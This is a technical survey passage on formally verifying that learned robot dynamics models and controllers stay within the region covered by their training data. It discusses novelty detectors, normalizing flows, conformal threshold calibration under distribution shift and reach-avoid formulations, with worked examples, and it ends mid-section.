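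B plays much the same role as L. With a single exact recording and the kernel κ(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2), σ is about 0.1 at a distance of 0.1, so the bound is close to B times the distance. But a Gaussian process can also combine recordings, so at the midpoint between two exact recordings 0.2 apart, σ is only 0.007, although the nearest recording is still 0.1 away. This improvement depends on f being as smooth as the kernel requires, whereas a Lipschitz bound allows for sudden changes in slope, such as when a robot's foot touches the ground.

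The theorem tolerates noisy sensors, which would make the slope estimate infinite, but Skovbekk and colleagues still assume that the dynamics themselves are deterministic. They also need a value for B. They point out that many papers choose such constants ad hoc, which strictly speaking invalidates the guarantee, and propose a formula instead:

B = sup |f| / √(inf κ)

with both extremes taken over the region.

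This formula can underestimate the norm, because a function can be small and still vary quickly. For example, κ is 0.9 for two points 0.46 apart. If f falls steadily from 1 to −1 between them, the formula gives 1.05 on that interval, but any function with those two values has a norm of at least 4.47. On large regions, κ becomes tiny and the formula gives much larger values, which may well exceed the true norm but are not guaranteed to. Skovbekk and colleagues also suggest bounding sup |f| with a Lipschitz constant estimated from data, which would have the same problems as estimating L.

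Unlike the planners, their method formally verifies closed loops. It divides the state space into cells and computes an interval for the probability of each transition between cells. Where data are sparse, σ is large and the intervals widen, so the verifier tends to return an undecided result instead of a false proof. If β is valid, this requires no explicit boundary for D.

Even for small systems, the method can produce wide intervals and take many hours to run. For a linear system with two states, the intervals were on average 48 times as wide as with known dynamics when the method had 100 recordings, and 16 times as wide when it had 2,000. For a car model with three states, a fixed controller and 100,000 recordings, refining the cells took 35 hours. After refinement, 49 per cent of the states by volume satisfied the specification, 26 per cent violated it, and the rest remained undecided.

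## Writing density estimators and novelty detectors into the verifier

A novelty detector is a function s that scores how much a state-action pair z differs from the training data. A density estimator p can serve as one, with s(z) = −log p(z). Given a threshold τ, the covered region is D = { z : s(z) ≤ τ }. The detector may be a network with thousands of weights, which makes D harder to write as inequalities than a box or a zonotope. The verifier can treat the detector as one more network, joined to the controller and the dynamics model.

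### Departure as a query

To prove coverage, the verifier searches for a departure and shows that none exists. For each step k below the horizon K, it asks a solver for states x₀, …, x_k and errors w₀, …, w_{k−1} that satisfy

x₀ ∈ R₀

xⱼ₊₁ = g(xⱼ, π(xⱼ)) + wⱼ, with every component of wⱼ between −ε and ε

s(x_k, π(x_k)) > τ

If no k has a solution, every state-action pair of the real system lies in D up to step K − 1. This follows by the same induction as before, even though the error bound ε holds only inside D. If some k has a solution, the model and its error bound allow the system to leave D, though the real system may never do so.

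The query for step k contains k + 1 copies of the controller, k copies of the model and one copy of the detector. With 64 ReLU units in the controller, 288 in the model and 100 in the detector, the query for k = 9 has 3,332 units. A smaller query, with only 164 units, starts from the enclosure Eₖ that the verifier has already computed and checks whether any x in Eₖ has s(x, π(x)) > τ. However, states in Eₖ that are not reachable at step k can cause a false alarm.

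### ReLU units in linear arithmetic

A layer of a ReLU network computes weighted sums, which are already linear, and then replaces negative results with zero. Suppose the verifier knows that a sum v lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. It can express y = max(0, v) exactly with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ v − l(1 − δ)

If δ is 1, these inequalities force y = v, and if δ is 0, they force y = 0. Units whose sum cannot change sign need no δ. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard solvers can decide, although solving time can grow exponentially with the number of binary variables. Marabou, a solver built for neural networks, works on the same piecewise-linear problem by splitting it into the two cases when necessary.

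The alternative is to bound the networks layer by layer. Tools such as CROWN replace each undecided unit with linear bounds, for example

y ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

and carry them through to the detector's output. If the resulting upper bound on the score is at most τ, the verifier has proved coverage without any binary variables. If it is higher, the verifier can split the input set or try the exact encoding.

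### Scores computed by networks

An autoencoder compresses its input to a shorter code and reconstructs the input from that code. It learns to do this on the training data, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar input. With ReLU layers, the reconstruction is piecewise linear. Squared error would make the score quadratic, but the largest absolute error in any component keeps it piecewise linear, which is easier for the solver. A departure then means that some component of z differs from its reconstruction by more than τ. For n components, this gives 2n linear cases, which the solver can try one at a time.

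Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a probabilistic relative of the autoencoder, to check test images that other tools had generated for image classifiers. On average, 42 per cent of the images were invalid by this test. Their score is the probability of reconstructing the input from a randomly drawn code. A verifier cannot encode this score directly. It could use the average code instead, but that would be a different detector and would need its own τ. Dola and colleagues used the score only for testing, not in proofs.

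An exact encoding also reproduces the detector's mistakes. Suppose the recordings have a = −x for x between −1 and 1, and the autoencoder has learned to project every pair (x, a) onto that line. It reconstructs (0.5, 0.5) with an error of 0.5 in each component, but it reconstructs (5, −5), which is far outside the data, perfectly. A bounding box around the recordings removes this mistake and adds very little to the encoding.

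Ensemble disagreement is also piecewise linear if the score is the largest difference between any two members' predictions, whereas the variance of the predictions is quadratic. Five members have ten pairs, and each pair gives two linear cases per state variable. Most of the added work comes from the extra networks, since the verifier must encode each member separately at the step under examination.

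*Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) describes a related, earlier method from optimisation that trains an ensemble of models on resampled data and requires a constraint to hold for a chosen share of them. This guards against errors in individual models but not errors they have in common.

### Trust regions from optimisation

Researchers who optimise over trained models ran into the problem of missing data independently. *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a wine producer seeking the chemical composition with the highest predicted quality. In the recorded wines, high acidity goes with low pH, but the solver chose a wine high in both. To prevent this, researchers add a trust region, which *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*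 (2021) defines as the set of solutions for which they trust the embedded models.

An isolation forest is one way to define such a region. Each of its trees splits the space at random thresholds, such as xᵢ ≤ 0.4, until it has separated the training points or reached a depth limit. Unusual points tend to be separated after a few splits, so they end up in shallow leaves. Shi and colleagues require every tree to place the solution in a leaf deeper than a chosen depth, and encode this exactly with one binary variable per leaf. On seven standard test functions, their constraints produced better solutions in less computing time than the previously proposed trust regions.

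The same rule makes a convenient coverage test, although Shi and colleagues did not use it for verification. Every leaf is a box, and a pair departs if it falls in a shallow leaf of any tree, so a box-shaped enclosure lies in D exactly when it touches none of the shallow leaves. With a hundred trees of up to 256 leaves each, checking this takes at most 25,600 comparisons between boxes, even in 16 dimensions. Deciding whether a box lies in a union of boxes is hard in general, but it is easier here because the forest provides the uncovered region as a list of boxes.

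Its weakness is that the outermost leaves are unbounded. A leaf with x₁ > 0.9 also contains x₁ = 100, and further splits on other variables can make it deep enough to count as covered. Shi and colleagues avoid this by scaling every variable to [0, 1] and forbidding values outside that range, and a verifier would need a similar limit.

Nearest-neighbour distance also has an exact encoding if it is measured as the sum of absolute differences. Shi and colleagues require a solution to be close to its nearest recording, using one binary variable per recording to select that neighbour. The program grows with the dataset, and their experiments used only a tenth of the data for this constraint.

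One-class support vector machines need a nonlinear solver. They accept a point z if

Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²) ≥ ρ

where the zᵢ are the recordings that training retained as support vectors, αᵢ and ρ are learned numbers, and γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, put this inequality into a global optimiser. A direct formulation gives the solver two extra variables per support vector, one for the distance and one for the exponential. They instead substituted the formulas into one another, so that the solver searches only over the original variables, and bounded the result with McCormick relaxations, which build convex and concave bounds for a formula from bounds on its parts. This was over 3,000 times as fast as the usual formulations.

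Bounding each term separately is simpler, but the result is loose in the same way as for the polynomial level sets. For support vectors at −1 and 1, with γ = 1 and both weights 0.5, the sum is at least 0.368 on [−0.2, 0.2], but the separate bounds add up to only 0.237. With ρ = 0.3, the verifier would reject this interval, even though it is covered, until it split it.

| Detector | Exact in linear arithmetic? | Main difficulty |
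|---|---|---|
| ReLU autoencoder, largest component error | yes | number of undecided units |
| Ensemble, largest difference | yes | a network copy for every member |
| Isolation forest | yes | outermost leaves have no limit |
| Nearest neighbour, sum of absolute differences | yes | size grows with the dataset |
| One-class support vector machine, kernel above | no | exponentials |
| Normalizing flow, additive coupling | yes | cannot represent holes or separate clusters exactly |
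| Normalizing flow, affine coupling | no | products of variables and logarithms |

The two kinds of coupling are ways of building an invertible network, and the difference between them is central to VeriFlow, described below.

### DFV: a generator in front of the network

A generative model is another way to keep a verifier on familiar inputs, because it turns a short vector of random numbers, the latent vector, into a new example that resembles the training data. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, connected such a generator to the input of a digit classifier and tested the combination on random latent vectors. They used sampling because the verification tools of the time could not do a complete check. They also showed 100 generated digits to five people, and classed four of the digits as rubbish or incorrectly identified.

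Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, turned this construction into a verification problem. Their method, DFV, trains a generator G, usually the decoder half of a VAE, and places it in front of the network N that they want to verify. The verifier then has to prove

for every ℓ in [−c, c]^d, the output N(G(ℓ)) satisfies the property

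where ℓ is a latent vector of d numbers. The tool receives a single larger network and a box of inputs, so it needs no new algorithm. If it finds a counterexample ℓ, the image G(ℓ) shows the failure.

The latent vectors follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and c determines how much of that distribution the proof covers. With 512 latent dimensions and c = 5, the box that DFV uses contains 99.97 per cent of it. Toledo and colleagues give a figure of 99.99994 per cent for a ball of radius 5, which is correct for d = 1. In 512 dimensions, samples lie about 22.6 from the origin, so the ball contains almost none of them.

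Their study combined seven tools with 93 generative models. Four tools were falsifiers, which search for counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist, and three were verifiers. In the first experiment, every tool checked each of 20 properties of a small clothing-image classifier five times. The decoder had only two latent dimensions and 24 hidden units. It used a piecewise-linear output layer instead of the usual smooth one because only one verifier supported other functions.

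The falsifiers' counterexamples looked like random noise without the decoder, but most looked somewhat like clothes with it. To measure this, Toledo and colleagues compared each counterexample with its reconstructions by a larger VAE. The decoder raised the median similarity from below 0.1 to above 0.6, but the measure is probably biased towards images from a VAE, since the counterexamples tended to score higher than real test images. The number of counterexamples also fell with the decoder, from 85 to 71 for the most productive falsifier.

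One verifier, nnenum, completed 25 proofs with the decoder, while no verifier proved any property on the original network. There were only 20 properties, so the 25 proofs must include repeated runs. The proofs also cover only a two-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional image space, because the decoder has two latent dimensions. Toledo and colleagues write that further studies must establish whether the generator represents the data faithfully.

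The second experiment varied the decoder in 90 ways but used only one falsifier. The third applied the same falsifier to DroNet, a network with over 475,000 units that predicts a drone's steering angle and the probability of a collision from a camera image. The falsifier found violations of all ten properties without a generator, six with a VAE, and two with a generative adversarial network, a generator trained to produce outputs that a second network can't distinguish from real data. The remaining properties may still be false, since a falsifier can miss violations. The researchers left the verifiers out of these two experiments because they did not scale to the larger networks.

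Although DroNet steers a drone, the experiment examined each image separately. It did not follow the drone's motion or check whether the next image would resemble the training data.

### Why a generator cannot prove coverage

A generator restricts the inputs to points it can produce, which amounts to assuming coverage. In a closed loop, it can supply the initial state, but the model and the controller determine every later pair. If the verifier also requires the next pair z₁ to equal G(ℓ₁) for some latent vector ℓ₁, the solver will discard every trajectory for which no such ℓ₁ exists, and those are the departures it should find.

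To prove coverage with a generator, the verifier would have to show that for every initial state there exists a suitable ℓ₁. Combining "for every" with "there exists" makes this much harder than the queries above, which only require checking whether a solution exists. Also, if the generator has fewer latent variables than outputs, its outputs form a surface with no volume. An arbitrarily small model error can then push a pair off the surface, and eroding the surface by any positive ε leaves nothing.

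The trust regions from optimisation can have the same problem. Shi and colleagues' nearest-neighbour constraints only require the distance variable to be at least the true distance. This works when the solver must keep the variable small. But if a verifier reverses the last inequality to search for distant points, the solver can set the variable to a large value and report any state as a departure. An exact search would need to make every absolute difference take its true value, which can take a binary variable for each coordinate of each recording. Similarly, a point lies in a convex hull if suitable weights exist, so a verifier must rule out every choice of weights to establish a departure.

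Detectors that compute a score directly from z avoid this. Since z determines the score, the solver can search for scores above τ as easily as for scores below it. An invertible generator also provides such a score, because running it backwards gives the only latent vector that could have produced z. The verifier then just has to check whether that vector lies in the permitted set.

### VeriFlow: density level sets as balls

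A normalizing flow is an invertible generator. Write φ for the direction from data to latent vectors and p_B for the density of the latent distribution. The density of the data is then

p(z) = p_B(φ(z)) · |det J(z)|

where J(z) is the matrix of φ's partial derivatives at z. The determinant measures how much φ stretches volume near z. In most flows it varies from point to point, so a point can have a high density because its latent vector is common or because the stretching there is strong.

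Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, use flows whose determinant has the same size κ everywhere. The condition p(z) ≥ c then becomes p_B(φ(z)) ≥ c/κ, which depends only on the latent vector. If p_B also falls steadily as the norm of that vector grows, the condition is equivalent to

‖φ(z)‖ ≤ r

for some radius r. A level set that may have a complicated shape among the data is therefore a ball in latent space. To obtain the level set that holds a share q of the flow's probability, the engineer sets r so that a share q of the latent distribution has a norm of at most r.

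The determinant stays constant because of how the flow's layers work. An additive coupling layer divides its input into two parts, u and v, and computes

(u, v) → (u, v + m(u))

where m can be any ReLU network. The layer shifts v by an amount that depends on u but does not stretch it, so the determinant is 1. To invert the layer, one subtracts m(u), so m itself need not be invertible. VeriFlow alternates these layers with invertible linear maps, which have constant determinants and let later layers mix the variables in new ways. Every part is piecewise linear, so a solver can encode the whole flow exactly.

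Affine coupling layers also multiply v by a factor that depends on u. This makes the flow more flexible, but the determinant then varies and the encoding contains products of variables.

The ball has flat sides if its norm is the sum of absolute values or the largest absolute value. The largest absolute value makes searching for departures simpler, because a point is outside the ball when at least one latent coordinate exceeds r or falls below −r. In 16 dimensions, that makes 32 linear cases. The sum of absolute values gives the ball 65,536 flat sides, though 16 binary variables can represent them all.

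One drawback is that φ is continuous in both directions, so it maps a ball to a single connected region without holes. If the recordings form two separate clusters, a level set that includes both must also include a bridge between them, where there may be no data. Schweidtmann and colleagues check for clusters and holes before choosing a detector. They grow balls around the training points and record when gaps close and clusters merge. An engineer could use the same test to see when this kind of flow is a poor choice.

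Abu Zaid and colleagues tested VeriFlow on a classifier of handwritten digits. They trained a flow on images of zeros and joined it to two copies of the classifier, one for a generated image and one for a slightly altered version. They then used the verifier Marabou to check whether both copies always gave the same answer. For changes of at most 0.001 per pixel, the proof took 3.7 seconds, about as long as checking 170 images separately with Marabou or 160 with another verifier, α,β-CROWN. For changes of up to 0.1, Marabou found a counterexample in about the time it takes to run 23 separate searches.

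The proof covers only a small box in the high-density part of the latent space, not the full level set. The researchers chose the smaller set because Marabou's outputs for the joined network differed from those of the standard software for running such networks, even after they had corrected several faults in how Marabou read the file. They also suspect that Marabou's bounds made the verification problem almost trivial. The runtime is therefore weak evidence of how long a proof over a full level set would take.

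It is also unclear whether the flows learned the right regions. The latent norms of the images passed a statistical test against the expected distribution at the 5 per cent level for only two of the ten digits. Every flow failed a further test of whether the latent vectors were spread symmetrically around the origin. Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that the level sets contain the real data well but probably also contain images unlike the data. A coverage proof that relied on these sets could therefore wrongly accept points unlike the data.

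A constant determinant also protects against a failure that can occur in Deep SVDD, a detector that trains a network to map the data close to a fixed centre and scores each input by its distance from that centre. If the network learns to map every input to the centre, the score is zero everywhere and every coverage proof succeeds. Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* that training a flow with a constant determinant minimises the same distance plus a term that penalises shrinking volumes, which prevents this collapse. Substituting such flows into three image-based detectors consistently improved detection. The benchmarks were industrial images, so the results are only indirect evidence about recorded transitions.

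The VeriFlow and DFV experiments restrict a network's inputs but do not check the later states of a closed loop. *Pixels to Proofs* checks those states, but against an ellipsoid instead of a learned network. Extending VeriFlow to a closed loop needs no new kind of constraint, since φ is a ReLU network like the controller and the model. The image experiments do not show how large a system the solvers could handle this way.

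### A two-step encoding

The earlier recordings with a = −x plus a little noise give an example small enough to solve by hand. The states run from −1 to 1, and nearly all the recorded actions lie within 0.24 of −x. One additive coupling layer with m(x) = x, followed by a rescaling, straightens this band into a square:

φ(x, a) = (x, (a + x)/0.24)

The determinant is 1/0.24 everywhere. With the largest absolute value as the norm and τ = 1, a pair is covered if |x| ≤ 1 and |a + x| ≤ 0.24.

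Suppose that the learned model is g(x, a) = 2x + a, with an error of at most 0.02 inside D. The recorded actions keep the state roughly where it is. The controller to be verified copies them, except that its motor cannot push below −0.6:

π(x) = −x + max(0, x − 0.6)

To check the first two pairs, the verifier writes, for j = 0 and j = 1,

yⱼ = max(0, xⱼ − 0.6)

aⱼ = −xⱼ + yⱼ

x₁ = 2x₀ + a₀ + w₀, with −0.02 ≤ w₀ ≤ 0.02

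and asks whether either pair can have |xⱼ| > 1 or |aⱼ + xⱼ| > 0.24. That makes four linear cases per pair, or eight in all.

For initial states from 0 to 0.8, the solver can return x₀ = 0.75 with w₀ = 0. The first action is −0.6, and the first pair is covered because a₀ + x₀ is 0.15. The next state is 0.9 and the next action is again −0.6, so a₁ + x₁ is 0.3, which is too large for the second pair to be covered. Checking only the states would miss this, because 0.9 is well within the recorded range.

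For initial states from 0 to 0.7, none of the eight cases has a solution. In the exact encoding, x₀ − 0.6 lies between −0.6 and 0.1, so the constraints on y₀ are

y₀ ≥ 0, y₀ ≥ x₀ − 0.6, y₀ ≤ 0.1δ₀, y₀ ≤ x₀ − 0.6δ₀

Since y₀ is at most 0.1, the next state x₁ = x₀ + y₀ + w₀ is at most 0.82. Then y₁ = a₁ + x₁ is at most 0.22, and both pairs are covered. The largest initial state for which this works is 0.71.

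Linear bounds can prove the same result without δ₀. The upper bound on the ReLU unit gives y₀ ≤ x₀/7, so x₁ is at most 8x₀/7 + 0.02, which is again at most 0.82. A verifier that treated the state and the action as independent would fail at the first pair, because it would combine a state of 0.7 with an action of 0.

The generator for the same region is G(ℓ₁, ℓ₂) = (ℓ₁, 0.24ℓ₂ − ℓ₁), with both latent variables between −1 and 1. If the verifier had required the second pair to come from G, the trajectory from 0.75 would have needed ℓ₂ = 1.25, which is outside this range. The solver would have discarded that trajectory and found no departure from any initial state up to 0.8.

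## Setting the threshold between covered and uncovered

In the two-step example, the threshold τ = 1 followed from the known width of the band. A trained novelty detector's scores have no such natural scale, so engineers usually set τ from the scores of recordings kept out of training. The standard procedure, conformal prediction, gives an exact guarantee, but a coverage proof needs a different one.

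### Conformal prediction

The engineer first chooses α, the share of covered data that the detector may wrongly reject. The next step is to score N held-out examples, sort the scores and set τ to the k-th smallest, where

k = ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and α = 0.05, τ is the 95th smallest score.

This works because the score of a new example from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case it is at most τ. As Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robust Validation*, this holds for any scoring function and any distribution, provided the examples are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

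The 95 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets. With a particular set of 99 examples, the true acceptance rate typically differs from 95 per cent by about two percentage points. With fewer than 19 examples and α = 0.05, k exceeds N, so there is no finite threshold.

### Calibrating on whole trajectories

Transitions from the same trajectory are not exchangeable with transitions from a new one, because each state depends on the one before. Suppose that one trajectory in ten runs through sparse data and has high scores throughout, and that engineers calibrate on ten trajectories of 100 transitions each. There is a 35 per cent chance that none of the ten runs through sparse data. If none does, τ falls among the low scores, and at least a tenth of future transitions exceed it instead of the intended twentieth. With a thousand independent transitions, an error this large would almost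 never occur.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives each trajectory a single score. The dynamics model predicts a compressed version of a robot's camera images, and an ensemble's disagreement about the next prediction measures epistemic uncertainty. A trajectory's score is the 95th percentile of disagreement across its transitions. Conformal prediction over these scores sets the threshold τ so that, with probability at least 95 per cent, a new trajectory from the same distribution has at least 95 per cent of its transitions at or below τ.

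This allows a few transitions above τ even in an ordinary trajectory, but a verifier counts a single one as a departure from the training data. Using each trajectory's largest score would remove the mismatch. Seo and colleagues rejected that option because the disagreement estimates are noisy, so the largest values gave a threshold that accepted too many unfamiliar transitions.

Calibration used 500 trajectories for a simulated car, 100 for a simulated block-pulling task and 30 for a real robot arm playing Jenga. For Jenga, both percentages were lowered to 90. Even so, 30 trajectories leave about a 4 per cent chance that the true rate for trajectories is below 80 per cent.

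Engineers who want a guarantee for the particular calibration set they have can use Learn Then Test. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*, apply it to the reconstruction error of a diffusion model, setting a separate threshold for each time step. At each step they use one state per trajectory, so the calibration states are independent. They try 2,000 candidate thresholds and keep the smallest for which a statistical test rules out a rejection rate above the chosen limit. In their experiments, the method guarantees with 80 per cent confidence that no step's threshold excludes more than 0.1 per cent of the distribution of reachable states.

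### What the guarantee leaves open

Both methods limit how often the detector rejects covered data, but not how often it accepts uncovered data, because the calibration set contains no uncovered examples. For example, a useless detector that gives every input the same score meets the guarantee, since τ equals that score and the detector accepts every input, covered or not.

This is the wrong direction for a coverage proof, as it was with Devonport and colleagues' theorem about polynomial level sets. Choosing a smaller α to be cautious can even make the problem worse. With 99 examples, reducing α from 0.05 to 0.01 raises τ from the 95th smallest score to the largest, which enlarges D.

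A score above τ is also weak evidence that a transition is uncovered when uncovered transitions are rare. Seo and colleagues argue that transitions scoring above τ can reliably count as out of distribution because few covered transitions score that high. But if one transition in a thousand is uncovered, and the detector flags all of these along with 5 per cent of the covered ones, about 50 of every 51 alarms are false.

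Measuring how well a detector catches uncovered inputs requires examples of those inputs. Seo and colleagues did this indirectly with a simulated Dubins car, which moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car fails if it leaves a straight lane. None of the 1,000 training trajectories leaves it, so failure can be detected only as something unfamiliar. The researchers used τ to train a safety filter, which overrides dangerous actions, and compared its classification of each state with an exact calculation from the true dynamics. They also raised and lowered τ by 0.3 and tried other detectors, all calibrated on the same held-out data.

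| Score | Threshold | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | calibrated | 93% | 95% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.3 higher (looser) | 98% | 43% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.3 lower (stricter) | 85% | 96% |
| Variance of predictions, noise not modelled | calibrated | 88% | 97% |
| Largest predicted noise | calibrated | 78% | 88% |
| Flow density of state and action | calibrated | 98% | 87% |
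| Flow density of state alone | calibrated | 99% | 56% |

Loosening the threshold gained five percentage points on safe states and lost 52 on unsafe ones. Tightening it did much less harm, so an engineer who is unsure about τ should choose a stricter value. The test covers only three thresholds on one simple system, and the 0.3 change does not carry over to a detector with a different scale.

The filter recognised from 56 to 97 per cent of unsafe states depending on which calibrated detector in the table it used, although conformal prediction offers the same kind of guarantee for all these detectors. The 95 per cent in the first row therefore reflects how well ensemble disagreement works on this car and doesn't follow from α = 0.05.

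### When the controller changes

Even the limit on false alarms applies only to trajectories from the same distribution as the calibration data. A new controller can visit the same states in different proportions. If sharp turns make up 5 per cent of the calibration data and have the highest scores, a controller that spends half its time turning sharply will exceed τ on about half its transitions.

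Small shifts can break the guarantee. Cauchois and colleagues calibrated 95 per cent prediction intervals on nine regression datasets, then reweighted the test data to favour one end of its main direction of variation. Even with slight reweighting, the intervals often missed the 95 per cent target, sometimes by a wide margin.

The effect of the shift in the example depends on what the engineer has calibrated. If it is a novelty threshold, the shift causes more alarms, so the verifier proves less but its proofs remain sound. If it is a bound on the model's error, as in *Pixels to Proofs*, the bound can be too small and the proof can be wrong. A bound that holds at every pair in D, such as one based on distance to the data, does not depend on how often the controller visits each pair.

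*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example of how a calibrated error bound can fail badly. The learned model predicts that the state x changes at a rate equal to the action a, but the true rate is −(1 + x)a. The state starts between 0 and 1 and is safe while x is at least 0. During calibration the action is always −0.3, which makes x rise, so every trajectory is safe. Over two units of time, the model error stays at or below 1.34 on 90 per cent of trajectories.

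A new controller uses this bound to keep x above 0. It chooses actions of at least 0.84, which raise x according to the model but lower it in reality. Every trajectory starts with a model error of at least 2.5 and becomes unsafe within 1.2 units of time. A coverage check on state-action pairs would reject this controller, since every recorded action was −0.3.

The controller depends on the error bound, which in turn depends on the trajectories the controller produces. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the same circular dependence for a car among pedestrians, who cross differently in front of a slow car than an accelerating one. If the controller is fixed, engineers can record new calibration trajectories under it, but they have to run it on the real system before verifying it.

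### Thresholds that tolerate a shift

Robust conformal inference keeps the guarantee valid for every distribution within a chosen distance ρ of the calibration distribution. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distribution of new scores is within ρ of the calibration distribution in total variation, the probability that a score is at or below τ falls by at most ρ. The engineer can compensate by calibrating at 1 − α + ρ instead of 1 − α.

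With 99 trajectories, α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.03, τ becomes the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th. With ρ = 0.045, τ would have to be the 100th smallest of 99 scores, so no finite threshold exists. Even with unlimited data, ρ must be smaller than α, so a 95 per cent guarantee cannot hold if 10 per cent of a new controller's trajectories have scores never seen in calibration. In the one-dimensional example above, the old and new errors do not overlap, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum.

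In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) tested the method on reachable sets. They trained a network to predict whole trajectories from the initial state, used a verification tool to compute a set containing its outputs, and widened that set by a calibrated error bound. They then increased the noise in the simulated system and measured how often the error stayed within the bound.

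| System | Guaranteed share | Shift allowed for | Estimated shift | Within ordinary bound | Within robust bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 80% | 0.15 | 0.145 | 70.9% | 88.6% |
| Quadrotor | 70% | 0.25 | 0.240 | 49.6% | 80.5% |
| Unstable oscillator | 77% | 0.225 | 0.209 | 55.7% | 95.9% |

The ordinary bound failed to meet its guarantee in all three tests, while the robust bound met it. However, Hashemi and colleagues changed the noise in these experiments, not the controller. They also built both versions of each system and used 300,000 trajectories to estimate the shift. An engineer with a new controller usually has no such estimate.

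Guaranteeing 77 per cent for the oscillator after the shift required calibrating at 99.5 per cent before it. If the errors followed a bell curve, this would make the bound about 2.3 times as wide. For the quadrotor, the final reachable sets contained all 10,000 test trajectories even with the ordinary bound, probably because the enclosures were already loose.

With a novelty threshold, tolerating a shift means raising τ, which enlarges D and admits more uncovered pairs. In the car experiment, setting τ too high did much more harm than setting it too low.

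Other distances allow different kinds of shift. Cauchois and colleagues use measures such as chi-squared, which depend on the ratio of new to old probabilities. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) points out that these measures exclude any new distribution that gives probability to outcomes impossible under the old one. Its alternative, as *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) explains, lets every score move by up to a fixed amount η and a fraction ρ of the scores move any distance. The engineer then calibrates at level 1 − α + ρ and adds η to the resulting threshold.

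### Limiting the shift itself

Changing the controller changes which state-action pairs occur but not what follows each pair, because the physics stays the same. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) treats shifts in which pairs occur separately from shifts in what follows them, and gets smaller prediction sets than Cauchois and colleagues' method, which guards against both together.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) goes further and limits the shift by design. A randomised controller's action probabilities are known, so the method can cap the ratio between the new controller's probabilities and those of a trusted one. It calibrates the cap using data from the trusted controller. The guarantee holds on average over situations and calibration sets, and only if the mix of situations stays the same. The method is of little use for deterministic controllers, because the ratio is infinite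 wherever the two controllers choose different actions.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' 2026 method does apply to deterministic controllers. In each episode, it records new trajectories under the current controller and recalibrates the error bound. Before switching to the next controller, it adds an allowance for how much the error could grow. This allowance is the largest difference between the two controllers' actions multiplied by a sensitivity constant. Calculating that constant requires Lipschitz constants for the true dynamics, which are as hard to estimate as L was for the distance-based bound. The constant also grows exponentially with the horizon, so the allowance can become very large for long trajectories.

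One test of the method used a simulated robot in a maze of 17 round obstacles, with 200 calibration trajectories per episode and a target of keeping the error within the bound in 90 per cent of trajectories. The error stayed within the bound in 66.8 per cent of trajectories with a single calibration, 87.2 per cent with recalibration but no allowance, and 99.8 per cent with both recalibration and the allowance. The allowance restored the guarantee but made no difference to safety in this maze, because the robot avoided every obstacle in all three cases. On an inverted pendulum, calibrating once was enough.

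## Counting departure from the data as a failure in reach-avoid problems

Once an engineer has set τ, the covered region D is fully defined, and a verifier can check whether a given controller keeps the system inside it. An engineer who is still choosing a controller needs to know from which states some controller could reach the goal without failing or leaving D. Treating departure from D as a failure turns this into a standard reach-avoid problem. Most experiments with this approach come from offline reinforcement learning and learned safety filters for robots. In these experiments, the approach reduces failures, but the robots also leave more tasks unfinished.

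### Reach-avoid sets and value functions

A reach-avoid problem has a goal set and a failure set. A state belongs to the reach-avoid set if some sequence of actions takes the system from there to the goal without entering the failure set on the way. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, point out that separately computing which states can reach the goal and which can avoid failure forever does not give this set. From some states, the system can reach the goal or avoid failure, but not both. From others, it will eventually fail but can reach the goal first, like a drone with just enough battery to reach its landing pad.

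A value function combines the two requirements in one number. In this section z is a state, as in the papers below, and not a state-action pair. Let ℓ(z) be a margin that is negative in the failure set and positive outside it, and let r(z) be positive in the goal set and negative outside it. (Hsu and colleagues use the opposite signs.) The value of a state is

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max{ r(z), maxₐ V(z⁺) } }

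where z⁺ is the state that follows action a. The inner maximum lets the system stop at the goal or continue with its best action. The outer minimum keeps the worst margin on the way, so no later success can make up for a collision. V is positive for states inside the reach-avoid set and negative for states outside it.

Safety filters leave out the goal and use V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z⁺) }, which is positive if the system can avoid failure forever. A separate task controller pursues the goal, and the filter overrides it when necessary.

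### The combined margin on a small graph

Let u be the uncertainty of the transition that led to z. To count departures as failures, the engineer replaces ℓ(z) with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(τ − u) }

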